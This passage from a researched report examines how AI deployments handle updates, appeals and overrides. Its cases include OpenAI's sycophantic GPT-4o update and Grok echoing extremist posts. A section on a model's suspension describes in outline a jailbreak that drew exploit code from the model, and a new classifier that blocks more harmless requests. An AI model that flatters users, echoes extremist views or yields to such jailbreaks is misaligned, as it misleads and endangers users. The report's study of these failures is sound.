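Organisations outside these regimes can use two general standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one of them, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The manage function includes a plan for monitoring a system after deployment, with mechanisms for appeal and override, incident response, recovery and change management. An organisation can use the framework as a checklist, but has to work out the details of each mechanism itself.

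ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, covers how an organisation manages its AI as a whole. The organisation must control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones, and reassess the risks when significant changes are proposed or occur. Independent auditors can certify that it meets the standard, which gives a small council some reassurance about a supplier it can't inspect. But the certificate covers the supplier's management system and is little evidence that version 4.3 handles duplicate payroll entries correctly. The council should still ask for the test results for the version it is about to install, and run its own fixed cases.

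## What has happened when AI companies changed models in use?

When OpenAI, xAI or Anthropic changes the model behind its own chatbot, it is both provider and deployer, and the new version can reach millions of people within a day. All three companies published accounts of changes that went wrong in 2025. Outsiders know most of the details only from those accounts, so the companies largely chose what became public. Any faults that nobody noticed or disclosed are missing from the public record.

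### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

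OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

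An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. Now suppose three changes each reduce that share by six percentage points. The honest answer still scores higher after any one or two of them, but after all three the main signal counts for 62%, and the flattering answer wins by 7.1 to 6.9. A developer who tested each change separately would therefore miss the problem.

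OpenAI ran four kinds of check on the combined update:

- Automatic tests of maths, coding, chat and personality.
- Safety tests, which could block a release but mostly concerned malicious users.
- Hands-on sessions by experienced staff, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".
- An A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

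The automatic tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

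The A/B test was a poor way to find this fault. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training. If people give flattering answers more thumbs-up ratings, the training encourages flattery and the test counts it as an improvement. Testing on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the result. Ruth's office would have the same problem if its provider trained the model on caseworkers' decisions and then judged it by how often caseworkers agreed with it.

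OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which applies to every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days. The monitoring and the rollback worked fairly well, perhaps because this fault was easy to see in ordinary use. A model that had become slightly worse at judging medical questions might have stayed in use much longer.

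OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" (Willison (2025)), and the company published a fuller one on 2 May. It promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also promised to test for sycophancy, run early trials with volunteers in some cases, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

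The promise to block releases matters most, because OpenAI had enough warning to stop this update. It is also the hardest to verify, because the public doesn't usually hear about updates a company decides not to release.

### Grok in February, May and July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. In February 2025 users found that its system prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had made the change without permission. In May it gave much the same explanation for a second incident, as The Decoder (2025) points out.

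At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began making claims about violence against white South Africans when answering questions on other subjects. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that the change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person who made the change had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. xAI didn't name the person or explain how they bypassed the review.

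If one employee could put a new prompt into use without a colleague's approval, the software evidently didn't enforce the review. Software didn't enforce the freeze that Jason Lemkin declared at Replit either. xAI could have set up the live system to reject any prompt that a second person hadn't approved, and the February incident had given it a reason to do so.

xAI promised more checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of the prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It kept the last promise at once. Newsday reported that the prompts were on GitHub that Thursday, among them the instruction "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media."

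By 8 July xAI had changed the prompt again, to tell Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Users accused the chatbot of a renewed tilt to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Publishing a prompt lets people criticise a change, but usually only after it is in use, and it can't stop a change that the company's own managers want.

That same day, Grok posted antisemitic messages, some of them praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that ran before the model received a post. It said the code had made Grok liable to echo the views of X users, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. xAI removed the code and said the underlying language model was not at fault. The company's promises after May had mostly concerned its published prompt, but this fault came from another part of the system. xAI would probably have caught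 it by testing each new release on a few dozen extremist posts.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025 some users complained that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic eventually found three faults, none of them in the model's weights, and described them in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025):

| Fault | What happened | Models | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
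| Wrong servers | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| Corrupted answers | A wrong setting made the model produce unlikely text, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Lost words | A fault in a compiler, which turns code into machine instructions, sometimes removed the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

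A customer who had chosen a fixed version of Sonnet 4 would still have received some of the bad answers. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

#### A repair that uncovered another fault

The third fault arose from an attempt to fix an earlier one. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and picking at random from the likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and added a workaround. In August 2025 engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround.

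But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely words, and for certain models and batch sizes this method sometimes gave completely wrong results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic has since moved to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

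Good records might not have prevented this. Ruth's office could lose a useful condition because nobody had written down what it was for, whereas Anthropic's engineers had a reason for their workaround, but it was incomplete. A team that removes an old workaround should therefore treat the removal as a separate change and release it separately from the repair meant to replace it.

#### Why the checks missed the faults

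Anthropic tests its releases on benchmarks, has engineers try them out, and gives them to a small group first. The benchmarks didn't detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

The fault was also hard to detect at first because only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. If a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, and a misdirected request is 20 percentage points less likely to get a right answer, the overall score falls by 0.16 points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misdirected, which would lower the score by 3.2 points. Testers might notice a drop that large, but only if the test questions went through the same system as customers' requests. Anthropic has promised to run its quality tests continuously on the live system.

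The harm was also uneven, because once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their next ones tended to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 messages each and 800 of those messages go to the wrong server. If chance spread the errors evenly, about 550 people would get at least one bad answer, most of them only one or two. If the errors fell repeatedly on the same users, 20 people might get 40 bad answers each while the other 980 got none. Some of Anthropic's customers reported serious problems while others saw none, and the company says these contradictory reports made the cause harder to find. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

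The first complaints came in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. On 29 August it made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers, which sent far more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply the same day, but staff didn't immediately connect the rise to the change. A list of every recent change, including those engineers considered too ordinary to matter, would have helped if shown beside the chart of complaints.

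Privacy rules also slowed the search because they limit when engineers can read customers' conversations, especially ones that nobody has reported. Relaxing the rules would help engineers find faults faster, but it would be a serious loss of privacy for all customers. Anthropic plans to build better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy, and asks users to report bad answers so that engineers have examples to work from.

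The dates in Anthropic's public notices also changed as it learned more. Willison (2025) quotes a notice from early September that described the first fault as resolved, with an end date of 4 September. According to the later report, Anthropic began deploying the repair that day but didn't finish on its own platform until 16 September, or on Amazon's until 18 September. On 12 September it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models, according to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025). A company that uses such notices to decide which cases to recheck should read the notices again a few weeks later.

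### What a customer can detect

Ruth's office could send the same 50 test cases through its model every week, but an office doing this would have had trouble detecting the misrouting. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the chance that at least one of the 50 does is one in three, and the answer to a misrouted case might still look fine. For customers who reached Claude through Amazon, where the share peaked at 0.18%, the chance was about 9%. Weekly tests are better at catching changes that affect every request, such as a new version of the model.

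Even then, the results are easy to misread. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 by asking whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that couldn't do the maths would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "not prime". The newer version had mostly switched its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime". After adding numbers that were not prime, Chen and colleagues reported a smaller fall, from 84% to 51%.

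The critics were right that the first result was weak evidence about mathematical ability, but a customer whose product depended on the old answers would still have had to repair the product. The lesson for a benefits office is to include both eligible and ineligible claimants in its test cases, because a model that never flags anyone as ineligible would get a perfect score on a test of 50 eligible claimants.

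### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many people had become attached to the older model or had built their work around it, and they protested. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised plenty of notice before any future removal. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date.

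The August removal came only three months after OpenAI had promised to communicate better about changes to ChatGPT. Strictly, that promise concerned updates, but replacing the model a person uses is a much larger change than most updates. Two weeks gave casual users time to save old conversations, but many organisations would need longer to test a replacement.

The two episodes also show that it is hard to judge a model by its popularity. Users liked the sycophantic version in the April test, and some were upset to lose GPT-4o in August. OpenAI had good reason to distrust the first reaction, but the second deserved more weight because suddenly losing a product can harm people who rely on it, even if the replacement is better.

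### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

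The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to find security flaws in software. The government's letter gave no specific details, so Anthropic at first had to work out what it had to answer. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and that withdrawing models over such narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

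Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested could do the same, including much weaker ones. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, though it reports that government researchers who tested its safeguards also thought them very strong.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access to Fable 5 resumed the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had no fixed date for its return. In the meantime, the obvious fallback was another Claude model or a competitor's. Few organisations can have depended heavily on Fable 5, since it had been on sale for only three days. The same order against a model in use for a year would have been far more disruptive.

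Fable 5 also behaved differently when it came back. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A blocked request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. A company that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June therefore needed to test it again in July and record which of the two models produced each answer.

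If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept serving American customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that developers and their customers now consider whether they need such controls. Collecting passport details from millions of people would create a serious privacy risk, so a provider may reasonably prefer a wider shutdown on the rare occasions when a government demands one.

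### OpenAI and Cursor

Customers can also lose a model because of a dispute between companies. In August 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several providers. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it planned to stop supplying Cursor and proposed to cut off access on 12 November.

In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it would end Cursor's access to its models because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said Musk's companies had violated contracts before. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership. It gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, but would not supply new models during that time. Cursor could choose an earlier end date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from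 Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

Developers could prepare by switching to another provider's model inside Cursor. Michael Truell, the company's chief executive, said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* explains that developers could also connect Cursor to their own OpenAI account, or reach the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI planned to keep supporting its own extensions, which work alongside Cursor. But Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, warned that a personal account could not reproduce several of Cursor's most convenient features, which needed access through Cursor itself.

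The cutoff never happened. On 12 November itself, OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement to keep its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and to add its newest ones. OpenAI gave few details but said the agreement included stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their output, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

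Developers who had spent October moving to another model turned out not to have needed to, but the extension came on the last possible day, so those who had done nothing were lucky. The easiest sensible preparation was probably to test a second model on the same work and keep its settings ready, without switching until the cutoff took effect. That would also have helped during the Fable 5 suspension.

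### How much notice is enough

The office that needed nine weeks to test and introduce a new letter-writing model would have had 13 days to spare with Cursor's 76 days, but too little time with the two weeks for GPT-4o or the few hours at most that Fable 5's customers had.

Published notice periods mainly help with planned retirements. Anthropic, for example, has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, which is slightly less than this office needs. Such a promise helps little when a government order takes effect immediately. It also may not help a customer who gets the model through another company, because that customer depends on a contract between the two companies that it usually can't read.

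Before signing, a deployer should therefore ask its supplier how much notice it would get if the model's developer ended its contract with the supplier, and which other model the supplier could offer the same day.

### Where each change failed

The table matches each case to the steps of a controlled change. The entry for Grok in July is partly guesswork, because xAI said little about how it had tested the code.

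| Case | Step that failed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Test, approve, notify | No test for sycophancy; OpenAI released the update despite testers' doubts and without announcing it |
| Grok, February and May 2025 | Approve | Employees changed the prompt without authorisation, in May by getting round the review |
| Grok, July 2025 | Probably test | Old code made Grok echo extremist posts for 16 hours |
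| Claude, August and September 2025 | Test, watch | Benchmarks missed the faults, and staff didn't connect complaints with recent changes |
| GPT-4o removal, August 2025 | Notify | ChatGPT users lost the model without warning |
| Fable 5 suspension, June 2026 | Notify | The order took effect at once, so Anthropic could give no warning |
| Cursor, August to December 2026 | None | OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, then kept the models available |

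## How many deployed systems have these mechanisms?

Most organisations that use AI never publish how they correct it, so nobody knows how many deployed systems have a working appeal, override or change procedure. The fullest count comes from the US federal government, whose agencies must list their uses of AI and answer questions about the riskiest ones. That count covers appeals better than overrides and barely covers change management.

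### What federal agencies have to do

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, sets minimum practices for high-impact AI in Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This can be true even if a person makes the final decision.

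Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding whether somebody still qualifies for a benefit. If Ruth's office were a federal agency, its model would therefore start with that label, and the office would have to:

1. test the model before using it;
2. assess its likely effects, with a review by somebody who didn't help to develop it;
3. monitor its performance and any harm it does;
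4. train the staff who use it;
5. provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm;
6. give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
7. let users and the public comment on it, where appropriate.

The qualifications leave agencies a lot of discretion over the two practices that would help Ruth most. An agency doesn't have to build a new appeals process if it can adapt an existing one, which seems sensible, but it should avoid unnecessarily burdening the person appealing. HMRC's 14-page letter would be hard to defend under that standard.

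The memorandum requires less for change management. An agency has to watch for changes to the system after deployment and plan for a new assessment after a significant modification. It doesn't have to release changes in stages or keep an earlier version ready.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and had to safely discontinue any high-impact use that didn't comply by then. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

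The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who gets no appeal can't rely on it the way a European claimant can rely on the GDPR. Its effect therefore depends on how closely OMB, inspectors general and journalists check compliance.

### What the 2025 inventory counted

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the 2025 inventory and labelled 445 of them high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, another 110 were in categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, but the agencies decided that these uses weren't.

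*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register rebuilt from OMB's data file, gives these totals for the two questions closest to the subject:

| | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |

Agencies answered in their own words, such as "Appeal Precluded by Law", and the register groups those answers into categories. Another person might sort a few differently, so the count of 16 could easily be 14 or 19.

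The register lists 16 appeal processes and 445 high-impact uses, a ratio of 3.6%. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* required answers only for high-impact uses that were fully deployed, but the 445 also include systems that agencies were still developing or piloting, and some that they had retired. The ratio therefore does not show that agencies broke the rules in the other 96% of cases.

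An agency that answered "in progress" in January wasn't necessarily late. Agencies had to send their inventories to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026, more than two months before the deadline for the practices themselves.

The result depends heavily on which uses the 16 are compared with:

| Compared with | Number of uses | Share with an appeal process in place |
|---|---|---|
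| All high-impact uses | 445 | 3.6% |
| Uses with any answer about appeals | 128 | 12.5% |
| The same, without "not applicable" | 94 | 17% |

None of these figures is a compliance rate, because the 128 uses with an answer aren't a random sample. An agency that had set up an appeal process had more reason to fill in the field than one that hadn't.

The most useful figure would be the share of deployed high-impact uses with an appeal process, but the register's totals don't separate deployed high-impact uses from the rest. Across the whole inventory, agencies had deployed 1,040 of the 3,611 uses, or 29%. At that rate, about 128 of the 445 high-impact uses would be deployed, which matches the number with an answer only by coincidence. At Veterans Affairs, which reported almost half of all high-impact uses, the rate was closer to 44%, and applying that to all 445 would give about 195. If all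 16 appeal processes belong to deployed uses, roughly 8% to 13% of deployed high-impact uses had one. An exact figure would require checking OMB's file line by line.

Even the higher figure is low for systems that can affect somebody's benefits or liberty. However, many high-impact uses don't involve decisions that people normally appeal. Veterans Affairs uses AI to help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and a patient who doubts the result needs a second doctor's opinion more than a formal appeal. The important safeguard for those systems is the doctor's ability to overrule the software, which the inventory doesn't record.

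None of the eight safeguards in the register covers overrides or change management. An agency could install a new model every week without testing it against the old one and still fill in every field truthfully, as long as it had tested the first version.

### How complete the answers were

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some of the risk management information OMB required. This is a fairer measure than the 16 out of 445 because it leaves out systems for which this information wasn't required. It is also strict, since an entry with one gap counts the same as an empty one.

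The Brookings figure is hard to reconcile with the register. If more than 85% of entries were incomplete, at most 66 were complete, even if agencies had deployed all 445 uses. Yet 128 uses have an answer about appeals, so at least 62 of those must have been incomplete in some other way or not deployed. Brookings may also have counted "in progress" as missing information, or used an earlier version of the file, since agencies were still changing their entries that month. The 85% is good evidence that reporting was poor in early 2026, but we can't use it to work out how many systems lacked an appeal.

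Brookings puts the number of agencies that took part at 41, and GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 56, though both give roughly the same number of uses.

### What changed after the deadline

In the weeks after 3 April, the technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its findings, published in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, are better than those in the January inventory for some agencies and worse for others.

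The biggest change was at Veterans Affairs, which filled in all nine risk fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It also took four others out of deployment, by retiring them or returning them to development, so the requirements no longer applied. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that didn't meet the standards. At both departments, the deadline seems to have served its purpose of making somebody choose between fixing a system and switching it off.

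Other agencies met only some of the requirements. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but according to its own inventory, it was still developing the monitoring and hadn't completed an independent review. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses met some of the requirements, but neither entry had any information about appeals. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.

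The departments of Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update. They matter more than most because together they reported 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 38%, and their uses include law enforcement. One of these is Mobile Fortify, an app that Homeland Security agents use to photograph a person and check their identity against a database. A mistaken match could be far harder to undo than a late benefit payment.

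Homeland Security published its update in July, over three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, who asked what had happened with these systems between April and July. The department should have stopped using them if they lacked the minimum practices then, and if they had them, it is hard to see why filling in the form took until July. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) still argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department fell short of even minimal transparency standards.

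Waivers were rare, or at least rarely disclosed. FedScoop describes one at the Department of Energy, for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department waived the independent review, although it didn't need a waiver because it hadn't classified the tool as high-impact. Few agencies openly claimed that an appeal or a fail-safe would obstruct their work. They had less conspicuous options, such as leaving the field blank or deciding that the system wasn't high-impact.

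CDT (2026) described the memorandum's first year as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". It attributed the gaps to reduced resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressure on agencies that were adopting AI quickly.

### What a blank or a completed field can prove

An empty field doesn't show that a safeguard is missing. When Homeland Security relabelled one border identity-checking system as not high-impact in July, it also erased its earlier risk answers, which were evidence of some work.

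The US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found something similar at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. It examined five deployed high-impact AI uses that help the IRS choose which cases to work on. Four had no documents about testing the data, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Staff said they had checked the data but, like Uber in the Amsterdam case, couldn't prove it.

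According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*, the fifth use did have testing documents, which also covered change management, oversight and validation. One in five is the closest thing to a federal figure on change control, but five systems at one agency are far too few to generalise from. Two of the five also had no impact assessment. The IRS promised to finish the missing assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

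The audit also raises doubts about the inventory's totals. The IRS had its own list of 225 uses in December 2025, but the consolidated inventory shows 129 for the entire Treasury, which includes the IRS. It shows four high-impact uses for the Treasury, although the auditors examined five at the IRS alone. The two lists may follow different rules about what to include, but readers of the public inventory would have no reason to suspect that the IRS list existed.

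Some systems are missing from the inventories. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, but its inspector general found an unlisted pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact, but the managers disagreed. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to list their uses.

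A completed field is limited evidence because the agency is reporting on itself. The appeal question covers only whether an established process exists, not whether the letter mentions it, how long a review takes or how many people win. An agency with a general benefits appeal could answer yes even if no claimant learned that a model had flagged them. Ruth's office could also answer yes, because it gave her 30 days to send in her payslips.

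An agency's AI inventory can differ greatly from daily practice, as Veterans Affairs shows. Its inspector general studied clinical staff's use of AI chat tools between October 2025 and February 2026. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports that the department couldn't identify which records staff had written with AI, so it couldn't check them for safety problems. Ruth's office would have the same problem without a version record, except that at Veterans Affairs the mistakes would be in medical notes. VA OIG (2026) notes that the department's own guidance had warned that generative AI could have "a significantly negative impact" on veterans' privacy and safety.

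The inspector general recommended that the department evaluate the chat tools as high-impact. Until it does, the tools' shortcomings can't reduce the number of complete entries. Even if all 90 completed entries are accurate, they may leave out some of the AI that doctors use most.

The numbers agencies do publish can also be hard to interpret. Military Times reports that one high-impact tool at Veterans Affairs, which helps fill in forms about veterans' exposure to toxic substances, has an accuracy rate of 98.12% and has assisted with more than 181,000 forms. If the rate applies to whole forms, about 3,400 of them contained an error. Whether that matters depends on how many of those errors claims processors caught before anyone relied on the forms. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the same outlet that "Show me, don't just tell me" is the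 central principle of oversight.

An inspector general could follow that principle by testing 50 deployed high-impact uses, chosen at random. For each one, the office would submit a fictitious case and try to appeal the result, ask the staff on duty to show how they would stop the system, and request the test results and approval for the most recent change. Fifty checks would give only a rough estimate, but it would be much more informative than 445 entries written by the agencies themselves.

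### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated some hiring algorithms since July 2023. An employer that uses one to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the software in advance.

The law doesn't require employers to offer an appeal. Their notice to applicants must explain how to request a different selection process, but they don't have to provide one. The law is still useful here because researchers have checked whether employers give this notice, which applicants need in order to challenge a decision.

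*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (3.3%). As with the federal inventory, these are not compliance rates, because the law applies only if the software plays a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges that for itself. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or may not use any such software. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

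The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), suggests that at least some of the missing reports were violations. The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same 32 companies. These cases are only potential because the auditors, like the students, had difficulty finding out what software a company uses. But a gap that large between two reviews of the same companies means that official violation counts reflect how hard the regulator looked more than how employers behave.

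### Britain's transparency records

The British government has a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, on which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. It is better for this purpose than the American form because officials have to explain in prose, rather than by ticking a box, how people review the tool's output, what training those reviewers get and how members of the public can appeal.

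Departments have been slow to fill it in. The government announced in February 2024 that the records would become compulsory for central departments. By January 2025 there were 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee in *Use of AI in Government* (2025). For comparison, about 32 of the 87 public bodies (37%) that replied to a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023 had already deployed AI, some with more than one system.

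More records have appeared since, but the register is still a collection of individual descriptions, and there doesn't seem to be an official count of how many records describe a working appeal. The tools with records are probably not typical, because departments are likely to publish first about the tools they are proud of.

### Surveys of companies

There is no inventory for private companies, so the available figures come from surveys, usually by firms that sell advice on AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI* (2025), one of the larger surveys, covered 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said employees review all of its output before use, and a similar share said employees check no more than a fifth of it.

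The question covered any content, from marketing copy to a chatbot's replies, so the 27% doesn't measure how often a person checks a decision about a loan or a job. "Review" could also mean anything from reading the evidence to glancing at the first line, so even reviewing every case, as Polish counsellors did with profiles, doesn't guarantee a careful check.

Surveys like this also count organisations rather than systems. Suppose 100 companies each use 20 AI systems, and 60 of them say they have a procedure for human review. If the procedure covers five systems at each of those companies, the survey result is 60%, but only 300 of the 2,000 systems, or 15%, have any review. The person answering may also not know about the other systems, which was a problem with ISACA's polls too.

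There seems to be no reliable figure for how many deployed systems have change management. Researchers would have to ask about one named system at a time to get a useful answer. They could ask, for example, whether the company can tell which model version made a particular decision last month, and whether it compared that version with the previous one on the same cases. They would also need to ask the engineer who installed the last update, because a senior manager may know only that the company has a policy.

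## Why do deployments lack them?

Nobody seems to have compared a large group of deployments that have these mechanisms with a similar group that lack them. The usual explanations, such as cost or a shortage of skills, rest on inquiries into particular failures, audits, and organisations' own accounts. Inquiries tend to follow scandals, so they reveal much more about the worst deployments than about ordinary ones. The known cases can still support or contradict each explanation's predictions.

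The best-documented case is Robodebt, the Australian scheme in which staff processed many debt notices without a proper review. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme investigated for almost a year, and its *Report* (2023) made recommendations on subjects ranging from legal advice to how staff report problems.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was rule-based automation, not machine learning. People wrote its algorithm, as AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) explains, whereas a machine learning model learns its behaviour from data and tends to be less predictable. An official could have checked any of the debts with a calculator, so the system's complexity doesn't explain the lack of correction.

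The fault was income averaging. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year. Suppose, with simplified rules, that a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earns nothing and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. She reports everything correctly. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, which would entitle her to only A$300 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. The software therefore calculates a debt of 13 × A$200, or A$2,600, even though she owes nothing.

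Students were especially exposed, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as an expert witness to the commission explained in Austaxpolicy.

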